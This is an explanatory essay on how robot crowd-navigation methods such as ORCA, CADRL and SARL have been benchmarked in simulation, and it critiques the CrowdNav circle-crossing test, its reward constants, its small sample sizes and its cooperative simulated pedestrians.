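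Displacement error, which measures how far a planner's path is from the recorded one, can rank a path that hits people above one that avoids them. Suppose two people stand talking in the middle of a walkway, and the recorded pedestrian goes around them on the left. A planner that takes the mirror-image path on the right has done just as well. But at every step it is twice as far from the recorded path as a planner that drives straight down the middle and into the two people.

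The recorded people also can't react to the robot, which is why Trautman went on to a live trial. If the robot stops in front of someone, the recorded person walks into it, and the test counts a collision that almost anyone would avoid in reality by stepping around the robot. The test can also miss harm, because a recorded person keeps an even pace when the robot cuts in sharply 30 cm ahead, while a real person might stumble or step back into a cyclist.

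Recordings of ordinary pedestrians contain almost no collisions, because people are good at avoiding them. A program trained on these recordings therefore gets hardly any examples of what precedes a collision, and displacement errors don't specifically penalize collisions. Kothari, Kreiss and Alahi (2020), in *Human Trajectory Forecasting in Crowds*, observe that developers train predictors to reduce displacement and expect them to learn collision avoidance along the way, but sometimes the predictors don't learn it. *Social NCE* (2020) describes a "notoriously high collision rate at long horizon" for two leading predictors, which become less accurate about where the neighbors are as they predict further ahead. The paper therefore checks those two for collisions only over the first four of the twelve steps.

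### A straight line against neural networks

By the late 2010s, researchers were competing to predict how the pedestrians in these recordings would move, using neural networks built to learn how pedestrians influence one another. *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues, 2019) compared several of these networks with a rule that needs no training. The rule assumes that a person will keep the same speed and direction as between their last two observed positions.

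| Predictor | Uses other people's movements | Average error | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | No | 0.39 m | 0.83 m |
| RED (neural network) | No | 0.44 m | 0.91 m |
| SR-LSTM (neural network) | Yes | 0.45 m | 0.94 m |
| Linear regression | No | 0.48 m | 0.97 m |
| *Best of 20 guesses:* | | | |
| Constant velocity with random angles | No | 0.28 m | 0.56 m |
| Social GAN (neural network) | Not in the version tested | 0.32 m | 0.60 m |
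| SoPhie (neural network) | Yes | 0.54 m | 1.15 m |

The constant-velocity model did best on average, but much of its lead comes from one scene, Hotel. Most people there walk up and down the picture, while in the other four scenes most walk across it, so networks trained on those four learned to predict sideways movement. Without Hotel, RED's average error is 0.43 m and that of constant velocity is 0.42 m. When Schöller and colleagues removed the bias by rotating the training paths at random, RED's error over all five scenes fell to 0.41 m. Constant velocity therefore rivalled the networks rather than beating them, but the networks gained no accuracy from having far more information.

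The lower part of the table follows the common practice of letting a program make 20 guesses and counting only the best one. Schöller and colleagues also made 20 guesses with the straight line, varying its direction at random with a standard deviation of 25 degrees. This again had the lowest average error, though Social GAN had lower errors in all three UCY scenes. Counting only the best guess rewards a wide spread. For someone walking at 1.34 m/s, the middle two thirds of those guesses span more than 5 m after 4.8 seconds. A robot can't know in advance which of the 20 is right, and if it tried to stay clear of them all, it would freeze.

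Schöller and colleagues then investigated why the extra information didn't help. Networks that received only the latest movement did as well as those that received the full 3.2 seconds. Adding the past movements of the 12 nearest neighbors increased the average error by 4 or 5 cm. Even when the researchers gave the networks the neighbors' true future paths, which no robot could have, the average error was still 2 or 3 cm higher than with no neighbor information. In one example, a network predicted that a pedestrian would walk into a group of people whose positions it had received in full.

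Perhaps pedestrians seldom affect each other's paths enough to matter, or perhaps they do and the networks couldn't learn how. Schöller and colleagues saw some merit in both explanations.

*You Mostly Walk Alone* (Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) measured how much neighbors contribute to a predictor's accuracy by deleting them from the scene and averaging the change in error over many combinations of deletions. On ETH, UCY and two other common datasets, neighbors contributed essentially nothing to the accuracy of the leading networks tested, although the developers of some had credited their networks' success to modeling interaction. On recordings of sports players, the same kinds of network did use the movements of others. This suggests that networks can learn at least some interactions and that the pedestrian recordings are the main problem. It doesn't settle whether networks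 could learn the subtler adjustments people make on a sidewalk, since an opponent in a game gives a player much stronger reasons to change course.

Kothari and colleagues had already tried to fix the benchmark, though not in direct reply to Schöller. They objected that researchers were testing predictors without checking that the chosen scenes contained interactions. Their TrajNet++ benchmark sorts paths into types, which *Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Pedestrian-Vehicle Mixed Environments* (2023) lists as static, linear, interacting and non-interacting. The benchmark concentrates on the interacting paths and also scores whether predicted paths run into other people, which displacement errors do not measure.

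This seems the right repair, because an average can hide the moments that matter for safety. Suppose that one pedestrian in twenty has to dodge somebody during the 4.8 seconds, and that a perfect model of dodging would cut the error for that person by half a meter. The average over all twenty would improve by 2.5 cm, about the size of the gaps between the better predictors in the table. A researcher could reasonably dismiss that improvement as noise, but the pedestrian who has to dodge is the one a robot might hit. Interactions could therefore be the whole problem for a robot despite the finding that they hardly affect average error. Even a well-chosen recording can't show how people dodge robots if there is no robot in it.

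Both habits have lasted. *Learn to Quantify Social Interaction with Constraints for Pedestrian Walking* (2026) still reports scores on ETH and UCY from the best of 20 predictions, and attributes the weakness of linear methods to their lack of social context. Meanwhile, *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026) describes a robot planner that predicts people will walk in straight lines at constant velocity.

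### A crowd model fitted to one shopping mall

By then, a group at ATR, a research institute in Japan, had shown that researchers could build a simulated crowd around a robot from the start. In *A Framework with a Pedestrian Simulator for Deploying Robots*, Shiomi, Zanlungo and colleagues (2011) wanted to know whether their robot would be safe in a shopping mall before deploying it there. The robot was a wheeled humanoid, 1.2 m tall, that moved at up to 0.75 m/s.

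They started from a version of the social force model for sparse crowds, in which the repulsion depends on how close two people will come if both keep going as they are. Colleagues had already fitted it to the paths of real pedestrians. What it lacked was the robot, so Shiomi and colleagues recorded 266 people during an hour in which a robot roamed a mall corridor offering information about shops. Two coders sorted the paths into four reactions:

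| Reaction | People | How the simulator reproduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Approach and stop to talk | 70 | Walks towards the robot and stops about 0.9 m away |
| Stop to watch | 69 | Walks towards the robot and stops about 2.4 m away |
| Slow down | 11 | Drops to 62 percent of normal speed within 4 m |
| Only avoid a collision | 116 | Follows the social force model |

Of the 266 people, 150 behaved in ways that a standard crowd model leaves out. Most of those 150 walked towards the robot, whereas repulsion in a standard model would push them away.

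Shiomi and colleagues measured how strongly people avoid a robot by having 14 volunteers walk towards one nine times each, after telling them that it would not swerve. They had expected people to keep further away from a robot than from another person, but the data did not clearly show this. They also built the robot's limitations into the simulation, including position errors of 6 cm and a delay of 0.35 seconds. These made the robot dodge too weakly, so the researchers strengthened its avoidance.

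The group then ran 1,000 simulations at each of five crowd densities in a corridor of 10 by 20 m. The robot had no collisions at densities up to 0.03 people per square meter, or six people in the corridor. It collided with 0.01 percent of the people who came within 5 m of it at a density of 0.04, and 0.02 percent at 0.05. The group counted a collision only if the centers of the robot and the person were less than 30 cm apart, which would put the middle of the person's body inside the outline of a robot 60 cm wide. The group also excluded collisions that the pedestrian caused, for instance by walking into a stationary robot.

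Based on this, Shiomi and colleagues tested the robot in a real mall corridor of the same size, at densities up to 0.03. Over two hours it made 27 trips and came within 5 m of 160 pedestrians. Coders checked the video for anyone who had to change direction suddenly to avoid being hit, a much stricter test than the one in the simulation, and found no one. One man kept walking up to the robot after it had turned away from him, and it avoided him again.

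The trial recorded no unsafe encounters among 160 people, which is consistent with the safety prediction. But the true rate could still be nearly 2 percent, so the trial could not have confirmed a figure like 0.01 percent. The corridor was also very quiet, with less than a tenth of the average density in the ETH and UCY scenes, and eight laser sensors installed in the building gave the robot everyone's position.

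Speed transferred less well. At the lowest density, a trip that would take 30 seconds in an empty corridor took 38 seconds in the simulation and 51 seconds in the mall. Shiomi and colleagues suspect that real people behave in more varied ways than the model, which reproduces only averages. If so, the simulation was too easy even though they had fitted it to a mall, and the difference made the robot slower but not less safe.

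Their approach answers several objections to borrowed crowds. The simulated people reacted to the robot in proportions observed among real shoppers, and a trial then checked the forecast. But the work has to be redone for each new setting. The 70 people who came up to talk did so because the robot was a talking humanoid that offered tips about shops, and a delivery cart would draw a different mix of reactions. Fitting the model also required a robot already operating in public and sensors in the building to track everyone around it. ORCA required none of this, and its source code was free to download.

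## 2016 to 2019: how one simulated crossing became the usual test

*Decentralized Non-communicating Multiagent Collision Avoidance with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2016) introduced CADRL, a method developed at MIT for training a program to avoid collisions. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts itself to collect more reward. The MIT group used ORCA both to help train the program and as a baseline for comparison. The first author, Yu Fan Chen, is not the Changan Chen who led the CrowdNav paper two years later.

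CADRL practises with two discs at a time. A neural network learns a value for each situation, which is high if the agent can expect to reach its goal soon. To choose a movement, the agent considers 35 possible velocities. For each, it works out where it would be one second later, assuming that the other agent keeps its recent velocity, and picks the velocity with the highest

reward during that second + discount × value of the resulting situation

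The discount is a factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Most of the calculation happens in training, so an agent with one neighbor needs only about 6 milliseconds per decision.

The network first learned rough values from 500 paths generated by ORCA. Two copies of the agent then trained with each other for 1,000 episodes, and the whole process took less than three hours. Agents trained this way often drove straight at their goals and left the other to yield, so the researchers subtracted 0.1 from the training value if an agent was delayed by less than one second while the other was delayed by more than two.

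The CADRL paper compared its method with ORCA mainly on extra time to goal, meaning the time a trip takes beyond a straight drive at the preferred speed. Over 100 random test cases with two agents, the average was 0.46 seconds for ORCA and 0.27 seconds for CADRL. With eight agents, it was 0.96 and 0.54 seconds. The results table also gives the average minimum separation, which for two agents was 0.12 m with ORCA and 0.20 m with CADRL, but it has no column for collisions. The paper's problem statement treats avoiding collisions as a condition that every solution must meet, and the comparison was about which method reached the goal fastest while meeting it. In each of these test cases, all agents followed the same method. The paper illustrates a CADRL agent dodging someone who walks straight on, but gives no statistics for such encounters.

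### A reward handed from paper to paper

CADRL's reward is 1 for reaching the goal, −0.25 for a collision, a smaller penalty for coming within 0.2 m of the other agent, and 0 otherwise. The MIT group kept this reward in two successors. *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Everett and colleagues, 2017) introduced SA-CADRL, which added penalties for breaking conventions such as passing on the right. *Motion Planning Among Dynamic, Decision-Making Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Chen and How, 2018) introduced GA3C-CADRL, which could take in any number of neighbors by using an LSTM, a type of network that reads its inputs one after another and keeps a running summary.

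The constants 1, −0.25 and 0.2 m stayed the same throughout this series and in CrowdNav. The CADRL paper gives them without deriving them. In the MIT group's extended account of GA3C-CADRL, *Collision Avoidance in Pedestrian-Rich Environments with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Everett, Chen and How (2021) write that optimizing such constants "is left for future work".

The penalty for closeness did change, at least in print:

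| Paper | Reward at a gap of *d* meters, under 0.2 m | Almost touching | Just under 0.2 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADRL (2016) | −0.1 − *d*/2 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| GA3C-CADRL (2018) | −0.1 + 0.05*d* | −0.1 | −0.09 |
| CrowdNav (2018) | −0.1 + *d*/2 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Extended GA3C-CADRL (2021) | −0.1 + *d*/2 | −0.1 | 0 |

Under the first formula, the penalty would grow as the agent backed away, then drop to zero at 0.2 m. This is presumably a misprint, and the second formula may be one too. Only the third and fourth make the penalty shrink smoothly to zero at the threshold.

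Testing methods also developed during this period. For GA3C-CADRL, Everett and colleagues ran 500 random test cases for each number of agents and reported how many ended with a collision and how many with an agent stuck. With ten agents, the earlier SA-CADRL had collisions in 6.6 percent of cases and got stuck in 14.2 percent, against 2.4 and 1.6 percent for GA3C-CADRL. With four agents, SA-CADRL had no collisions, while GA3C-CADRL had them in 0.8 percent of cases. GA3C-CADRL had trained among a more varied crowd than CrowdNav's, including agents that stood still or drove straight ahead whatever happened.

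### The CrowdNav crossing

Changan Chen and colleagues, at EPFL in Lausanne, wrote their simulation in Python. The pedestrians start at random points on a circle with a radius of 4 m and walk to the opposite side, so their straight paths all run through the middle. Small random shifts to the starting points and goals break the symmetry. ORCA moves the pedestrians, with parameters drawn at random so that they don't all behave identically. (The CADRL paper had already used six agents swapping places across a circle as an illustration.)

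Kapoor and Bachiller (2023), in their paper on a later simulator, *SocNavGym*, describe the setting as "an otherwise empty space". It isn't especially crowded either. Rosano, Leocata and colleagues (2025) test with five pedestrians in *CrowdSim++*, an extension of the original simulator. In a circle of this size, that is 0.1 people per square meter, about a third of the average in the ETH and UCY scenes, although here everyone bunches up in the middle.

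The simulated robot always knows the exact position, velocity and radius of every pedestrian, but not their goals or preferred speeds. A real robot has to estimate positions, velocities and radii from its sensors. The simulated robot can also move in any direction and instantly reach any velocity it chooses. *DiPCAN*, which presents a navigation method from Naver Labs Europe, criticizes policies that assume precise tracking because they need expensive laser sensors and tracking software that is "complex and brittle".

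At each time step, the robot receives

- −0.25 if it has touched somebody,
- −0.1 + *d*/2 if the smallest gap *d* to anyone was under 0.2 m,
- 1 if it has reached its goal,
- 0 otherwise.

A collision ends the episode. There is no explicit penalty for being slow, but the discount has that effect. With the paper's discount factor of 0.9 and a preferred speed of 1 m/s, a reward shrinks by a tenth for every second the robot has to wait for it. Arriving after ten seconds is then worth 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35, and arriving after nine is worth 0.39. (The average rewards in the paper fit this reading. SARL, the method the paper introduces, needed 10.55 seconds on average and earned 0.338.)

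These numbers determine how much collision risk the reward allows. Suppose a shortcut saves one second but might lead to a collision after five seconds. The second saved is worth about 0.04. The collision would subtract 0.25 × 0.9⁵, or 0.15, and forfeit the 0.39 for arriving, a total loss of 0.54. The shortcut therefore raises the expected reward as long as it adds less than about a 7 percent risk of hitting somebody. No hospital would accept that risk for its medicine cart to save a second. Trained robots didn't necessarily take such risks, because an open circle often has a path that is both fast and safe. But their training still weighed collisions against time, at a rate nobody seems to have chosen deliberately.

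The penalty for coming close to a pedestrian is smaller still. A robot that spends one time step 10 cm from a pedestrian, five seconds into the run, loses 0.03, less than it gains by saving a second. The penalty ends at 20 cm, so the robot earns the same for passing a stranger at 21 cm as at 3 m. In proxemics, the personal zone extends six times as far as this threshold. Kapoor and Bachiller call the threshold arbitrary and note that the penalty is the same whether the robot approaches somebody from the front or from behind. Their own simulator sets the discomfort threshold at 0.6 m by default and counts 0.45 m as personal space. They consider rewards of this kind suited to collision avoidance among agents in general, which they see as an easier problem than social navigation.

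Kapoor and Bachiller also found that the choice of reward can affect collisions. They trained the same learning program once with a reward of this kind and once with a penalty learned from people's ratings of robot behavior. In three kinds of simulated room, with 100 test runs each, the first version hit people in 12, 8 and 17 percent of runs, and the second in 0, 2 and 1 percent. Training runs differ in many ways, so the exact gaps may not repeat, but the second version hit people less often in all three kinds of room.

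### How SARL chooses its next movement

Changan Chen and colleagues built the crossing to test SARL. CADRL had learned from pairs, and in a crowd it judged each possible movement by the one neighbor for whom it looked worst. SARL instead takes in the whole crowd in four steps:

1. For each pedestrian, a neural network turns the robot's state and the pedestrian's state into a list of numbers describing that pair.
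2. A second network gives each pedestrian an attention score, and a standard formula converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.
3. The program multiplies each list by its weight and adds them up, which yields one description of the crowd however many people are in it.
4. A last network estimates the value of the situation from this description and the robot's own state.

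The robot compares 80 possible velocities, five speeds in each of 16 directions, and picks the best, as CADRL does. A variant called LM-SARL adds a small map of the neighbors around each pedestrian, so the robot can account for how people affect one another. In one example from the paper, LM-SARL gave the highest weight to someone who was about to come close rather than to the nearest person.

SARL first imitated ORCA over 3,000 episodes and then practised for 10,000 episodes, which took about ten hours on a single desktop processor. During practice it had another advantage over its predecessors, because its training program took the neighbors' exact next positions from the simulator. CADRL had estimated those positions by assuming that each neighbor would keep its current velocity.

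In this experiment, ORCA therefore controlled the pedestrians, provided the robot's initial training and served as one of the baselines.

### The two results tables

The researchers ran 500 random test cases in each of two settings. In the first, the pedestrians avoid one another but ignore the robot. In the second, they react to it. The other baselines were CADRL and LSTM-RL, which adapts GA3C-CADRL's method of encoding the crowd.

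| Method | Success | Collision | Time | Discomfort | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pedestrians ignore the robot:* | | | | | |
| ORCA | 43% | 57% | 10.86 s | – | 0.054 |
| CADRL | 78% | 22% | 10.80 s | – | 0.222 |
| LSTM-RL | 95% | 3% | 11.82 s | – | 0.279 |
| SARL | 100% | 0% | 10.55 s | – | 0.338 |
| LM-SARL | 100% | 0% | 10.46 s | – | 0.342 |
| *Pedestrians react to the robot:* | | | | | |
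| ORCA | 99% | 0% | 12.29 s | 0% | 0.284 |
| CADRL | 94% | 3% | 10.82 s | 10% | 0.291 |
| LSTM-RL | 98% | 2% | 11.29 s | 5% | 0.299 |
| SARL | 99% | 1% | 10.58 s | 2% | 0.332 |
| LM-SARL | 100% | 0% | 10.59 s | 3% | 0.334 |

Where success and collisions don't add up to 100 percent, the robot ran out of time in most of the remaining runs. The upper half has no discomfort figures because the researchers removed the penalty for closeness from the reward in that setting, so the robots had no incentive to keep any distance from people beyond not touching them.

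ORCA's success rate rises from 43 percent when pedestrians ignore the robot to 99 percent when they react to it. An ORCA robot assumes that each pedestrian will do half of the avoiding. If they don't, it often can't make up the missing half in time in the busy middle of the circle. The pedestrians that react run the same rule as the robot, so its assumption about them is exactly true. Changan Chen and colleagues expected the failure with unreactive pedestrians and attribute it to this assumption.

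The 43 percent is a fair result for a robot that wrongly assumes pedestrians will help avoid collisions, but it is a poor baseline for judging SARL. SARL had trained for 10,000 episodes among pedestrians who ignored it, and had learned that they would not make way. ORCA had no such training. A version of ORCA that makes the whole change in velocity itself would have been a fairer baseline and would have needed only a small change to the formula, but the comparison doesn't include one.

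In the reactive setting, which the researchers consider more realistic, the safety figures favor ORCA, the old rule. ORCA and SARL both succeeded in 99 percent of cases, but SARL hit somebody in 1 percent and spent 2 percent of its time within 20 cm of people, while ORCA did neither. LM-SARL also avoided collisions, but it sometimes came within 20 cm of people. The learned policies were about 1.7 seconds faster per crossing and earned more reward, which mostly measures time. The researchers describe ORCA's behavior here as "short-sighted and conservative", though conservative behavior might be acceptable to someone deploying a robot in a hospital corridor.

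According to a note under the table, ORCA has zero collisions and discomfort "by design". As part of that design, the researchers added 0.1 m to the radius in ORCA's calculations so that it would keep a comfortable distance. The margin matters because ORCA's mathematical guarantee against collisions doesn't automatically hold in software. Everett and colleagues report that when they ran ten ORCA agents without enlarging their radii, more than half of the experiments had a collision, which they attribute to numerical issues. When they enlarged the radii by 5 percent, more agents got stuck.

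The phrase applies beyond ORCA's row, because all the robots in the lower half of the table met pedestrians programmed to avoid them. A low collision count there may reflect the robot's skill, the pedestrians' help or both, and the table doesn't show how much each contributed. Researchers later tried to separate the two by sending a blind robot through simulated crowds.

### What 500 runs can show

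In the setting where pedestrians ignored it, SARL completed all 500 test cases. The true collision rate could still be above zero. If the chance of a collision in each run is *p*, the chance of seeing none in 500 independent runs is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰. The largest *p* for which this is still at least 5 percent comes from

(1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.006

So at 95 percent confidence, 500 clean runs are compatible with a collision rate of up to about 0.6 percent. (A common shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of runs.)

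If each run counts as one encounter, a robot that meets people 200 times a day and has a collision rate of 0.6 percent would average 1.2 collisions a day. The chance of at least one collision on a given day would be 1 − 0.994²⁰⁰, or 70 percent. The true rate may well be far lower, but the experiment can't distinguish a robot that never hits anyone from one that hits someone on most days.

On the same scale, SARL's 1 percent collision rate among reactive pedestrians would mean two collisions a day, and CADRL's 3 percent would mean six. LM-SARL's rate in that setting may not be exactly zero, because the table rounds to whole percentages and would show two collisions in 500 runs as zero. Two collisions in 500 runs would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.3 percent.

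Running more tests would have been feasible. Supporting a claim of at most one collision a month, or one in 6,000 encounters, would take about 18,000 runs without a collision. SARL's training took about 3.6 seconds of computing per episode, including the learning, so 18,000 runs at that pace would take 18 hours on the same processor. The 500 runs the paper reports add up to less than an hour and a half of simulated driving, whereas RHINO drove for 47 hours.

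More runs would narrow the uncertainty only for this trained network at this crossing. The calculation assumes that future encounters are generated in the same way as the test cases, with the same circle, the same ORCA pedestrians and the same perfect knowledge of where they are. A second network trained with the same method might have a different collision rate. No number of simulated runs can establish an upper limit on the collision rate in a real corridor, where the robot may fail to detect somebody.

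### One sentence about the real world

The CrowdNav paper's section on real-world experiments is one sentence long. It says that the researchers also examined the trained policy on a Segway robot, and it links to a video. It doesn't report how many runs they made, how many people the robot met, or whether anyone had to intervene.

A year earlier, Yu Fan Chen and colleagues at MIT had reported more detail about their test of SA-CADRL. They sent a robot to ten random goals in a campus building, on average more than 50 m apart, at about 1.2 m/s. The people it met were students going to lectures and tourists, not testers. About ten of them a minute came within 2 m of the robot, and a safety driver walking 5 m behind never had to intervene. The robot also added a comfort zone to its estimate of each person's size, so it didn't rely on 0.2 m alone.

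Ten trips of 50 m at that speed take about seven minutes, so at least about 70 people came close. With no failures in 70 encounters, the failure rate could still be as high as about 4 percent. The simulation gave a much tighter limit, but this one comes from a test with real people, real sensors and a robot with momentum. In 2018, the group too switched to a short description and a video for its robot test of GA3C-CADRL. By then the papers gave precise numbers for the simulation but hardly any for the robot.

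### Why the crossing spread

The code was public from the start. Ecosyste.ms' *CrowdNav*, a catalogue entry for the repository, dates the repository to July 2018 and lists a permissive license. By mid-2024, 568 GitHub users had bookmarked it and 166 had copied it. These figures don't count published papers, but they suggest wide use for a specialized research tool. The short instructions give one command to train SARL and another to run either ORCA or SARL on the 500 test cases. Anyone with a new policy could compare it with both in about a day, most of it spent training SARL.

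Researchers who built on the simulator have given some of their reasons. Rosano and colleagues mention that it is open source and uses Gym, a standard interface that lets researchers plug in existing learning programs. They also argue that collecting the same experience with a real robot would take too long and endanger expensive hardware. Kapoor and Bachiller say that many reinforcement learning researchers may avoid more elaborate simulators because some depend on a game engine and a large robotics software package, which take effort to install and more computing power to run. A researcher who only wants to study a robot's decisions can leave out cameras and physics.

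Training a robot to move through crowds took more episodes than researchers could practically collect with real people. SARL trained on 13,000 episodes, and GA3C-CADRL needed about two million. The cafeteria study collected 488 runs in three months, and at that pace 13,000 would take more than six and a half years. A learning robot also has to make mistakes. SARL chose half of its movements at random at the start of training, and no ethics board would allow that around people in a cafeteria.

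Ready-made baselines also saved researchers work. *A comparative evaluation of machine learning methods for robot navigation* (2020), for example, used the trained SA-CADRL network that the MIT group had put online instead of training one from scratch. The MIT group later released its own simulator, gym-collision-avoidance, whose documentation includes a guide titled *Compare a new policy to the baselines*.

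If the MIT group also shared its work, openness alone can't explain why CrowdNav caught on. Timing may have helped. The 2018 paper on GA3C-CADRL announced a trained policy packaged for robots and a set of training data, while CrowdNav offered everything needed for training and testing that same year. The crossing is also easy to describe in one sentence and draw in one figure. Once a few papers had reported results on it, the next group had a practical reason to use it too, since it would otherwise have had no results to compare with its own. These explanations aren't documented the way the license and the commands are, and confirming them would take interviews or old peer reviews.

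Researchers reused the settings along with the code. In 2025, Rosano and colleagues still used ORCA pedestrians who ignore the robot, the 0.2 m threshold and 500 test runs for each scenario, and wrote that they had found the original reward function suitable. Their main change was adding obstacles. A SARL robot trained at a crossing without obstacles then succeeded in 47 percent of runs with a single obstacle and collided in 43 percent. This is unsurprising because the original SARL cannot perceive obstacles, but it shows how much the perfect score depended on their absence. With a laser sensor and training among obstacles, the best version succeeded in 75 percent of runs.

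The first paper left little room for improvement on the original crossing. LM-SARL had a success rate of 100 percent in both settings, so a new method could at best match it on safety and had to be faster to beat it.

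## 2020 and 2021: researchers test the simulated crowd itself

In 2020 and 2021, two groups of researchers examined the crowd models used to produce scores like those at the CrowdNav crossing. One group asked whether the models' assumptions would hold for a real robot. The other ran deliberately crude robots through simulated crowds to see how well they would score.

### What everyone in a simulated crowd knows

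Fraichard and Levesy (2020), in *From Crowd Simulation to Robot Navigation in Crowds*, asked whether a robot among real people could use the methods that steer simulated pedestrians. They found that these methods rely on two assumptions that would not hold for a real robot, so they designed a test protocol that relaxes both. They tested three representative methods with this protocol and found safety problems in all three. They concluded that each would cause collisions in the real world, though they considered one the most promising to adapt for a robot.

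Mavrogiannis and colleagues, who take up both assumptions in their survey, call them homogeneity and omniscience.

Homogeneity means that every agent follows the same rule. This is still true in CrowdNav, even though it draws each pedestrian's parameters at random. One ORCA pedestrian may be faster or wider than another, but each does half of the avoiding. When the robot runs ORCA, the pedestrians also do half of the avoiding unless they are set to ignore it, as they were in the setting where Changan Chen and colleagues saw it collide in most runs.

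Omniscience means that every agent knows the state of every neighbor, which for ORCA is the neighbor's position, velocity and size. A real robot has to estimate these, and small errors in measured position can become large errors in predicted position. Suppose it measures a person's position every quarter of a second, with an error that has a standard deviation of 6 cm, and calculates the velocity from the last two readings. The error in the sideways velocity then has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.06/0.25, or 0.34 m/s. Over two seconds, a velocity error of one standard deviation puts the predicted position off by 0.68 m, which is more than the 0.6 m between the centers of two touching discs with a radius of 0.3 m. The robot can average over more readings, but then it takes longer to notice that the person has turned, and averaging doesn't help it detect someone it can't see, such as a child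 hidden behind an adult.

The simulated pedestrians are omniscient too, which is easier to overlook. An ORCA pedestrian steps aside for a robot approaching silently from behind just as it would for one in front, while a real person reading a message on a phone might not step aside for either. A benchmark can therefore give the robot realistic, imperfect sensors and still surround it with pedestrians who always detect it.

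Fraichard and Levesy tested these methods as robot controllers, so their result doesn't directly show that a crowd of such agents is a bad test. Relaxing an assumption also shows only that a method depends on it, not how often people in a corridor would violate it. But if a method becomes unsafe when people violate the assumption, a crowd in which nobody does, such as CrowdNav's, won't expose the problem.

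### A robot with no sensors

Mavrogiannis and colleagues posted their survey in March 2021, and the journal version followed in January 2023. Most of it reviews other people's work, but it also includes their own simulation study. They adapted the CrowdNav code and sent several kinds of robot through two crowds, one where all pedestrians ran ORCA and one where they all ran the social force model.

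Mavrogiannis and colleagues changed the circle-crossing task so that each pedestrian who arrives immediately gets a new goal back across the circle. The crowd therefore never thins out, and a robot can't simply wait until everyone has gone. The researchers used eight crowd sizes, from 5 to 49 pedestrians, with 100 random scenarios each, and recorded the average time to the goal and the average number of collisions.

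Two of the robots were deliberately simple:

- The blind robot receives no sensor data at all, so it can do nothing about the people in front of it.
- The stopping robot drives straight towards its goal and stops whenever it comes within 0.2 m of a person. It never steers around anybody.

The others were ORCA and four learned policies: CADRL, SARL and two versions of relational graph learning, which represents the crowd as a network of agents. One version predicts that pedestrians will keep their current velocity, while the other plans using a model that predicts where they will go.

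Among ORCA pedestrians, both simple robots reached the goal faster than the ORCA robot, however large the crowd. This is less surprising for the blind robot, because if it drives straight at full speed, no robot with the same top speed can arrive sooner. The comparison measures travel time, and the discussion of it gives no collision figure for the blind robot among ORCA pedestrians. The robot may have hit some of them, so its fast time is little evidence of safety.

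The stopping robot's result is harder to dismiss. The robot loses time whenever somebody is close, so it can only have been fast if pedestrians rarely stayed in its way. Mavrogiannis and colleagues also compared it with the learned policies on time and collisions together, with 7 and with 28 pedestrians. They write in the caption that it outperformed all of the learned methods, but also that it was nearly identical to the best of them. Presumably it roughly tied with the best and beat the rest, even though it follows a one-sentence rule and the learned policies came from years of work on neural networks and attention scores and thousands of training episodes.

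Both simple robots did badly among the social-force pedestrians. The blind robot collided in more than 70 percent of cases. The stopping robot failed to reach its goal once the crowd was dense enough, presumably because a pedestrian was nearly always within 0.2 m of it. This is the freezing robot problem again, although this robot makes no predictions.

### How dense was "dense"?

The crowd densities the study reports for these runs don't match the floor area. Mavrogiannis and colleagues give the circle a radius of 3 m, which makes an area of about 28 m², but they report densities of 0.05 people per square meter for 7 pedestrians and 0.19 for 28. That area would give densities of 0.25 and 0.99, about five times as high. The mismatch appears in both the preprint and the published version of the survey.

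The error may be in the radius. A circle with a radius of 3 m has room for only 31 discs of the stated size along its edge, so 49 pedestrians and a robot couldn't all start there without overlapping unless the program moved some of them off the line. The stated densities would fit a floor of about 144 m², such as a square with 12 m sides.

The survey reports that the stopping robot fails at densities above 0.2 people per square meter. If the stated densities are correct, the robot copes with 28 pedestrians and first fails with 35, but if the radius is correct, it already fails with 7. The largest crowd, with 49 pedestrians, would have 0.34 people per square meter in the first case, about average for the ETH and UCY recordings, and 1.7 in the second, far denser than any of those scenes.

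A collision share of 70 percent is also hard to judge. If seven people stood still at random places inside the circle, a robot driving straight across the middle would hit anyone whose center was within 0.6 m of its line. With a radius of 3 m, that strip covers a quarter of the floor, so the chance of missing all seven people is about 0.75⁷, or 13 percent, and the robot would collide in 87 percent of crossings. In a circle of 144 m², it would collide in about 57 percent. The social-force crowd may therefore have reduced the blind robot's collisions a little or hardly at all, depending on the size of the circle and the number of people in it.

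The head counts don't depend on the floor area, so "7 pedestrians" and "28 pedestrians" are safer descriptions of these tests than any density.

### Why the ranking changed with the crowd

Mavrogiannis and colleagues offer two explanations for the ORCA robot's poor time among ORCA pedestrians. One is that ORCA chooses a velocity for the next moment and does not plan the shortest overall path, which a robot that drives straight at its goal follows automatically. The other is that ORCA pedestrians cooperate, and a naive robot can exploit this.

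In the second crowd, made up of social-force pedestrians, the stopping robot drove just as straight but did worse than the other methods. If ORCA's short-sightedness fully explained the robot's success among ORCA pedestrians, the robot should have kept its advantage here. So the cooperation of the ORCA pedestrians must account for much of that success.

A good score in an ORCA crowd is therefore weak evidence of skill. The CrowdNav results table did not include a robot that makes no effort to steer around people, though adding one would have been easy because neither simple robot needs training.

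Some ORCA results are still useful, such as CADRL's 3 percent collision rate, because hitting people even in a crowd where everyone makes way is a bad sign. But avoiding collisions in such a crowd is only weak evidence that a policy is safe.

Mavrogiannis and colleagues go further in the survey and suggest that what happened in the social-force crowd is "more likely to appear in a real-world setting". They expect algorithms that beat the simple robots there, or in an even more varied crowd, to do well in reality. This is plausible, because a robot with no sensors would probably run into real people too. But the study contains no real people, so it provides no evidence that the simulated results carry over to reality. They also state in the survey that there is currently no way to evaluate how crowd models compare with real crowds, because there are too few recordings for a proper statistical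 analysis.

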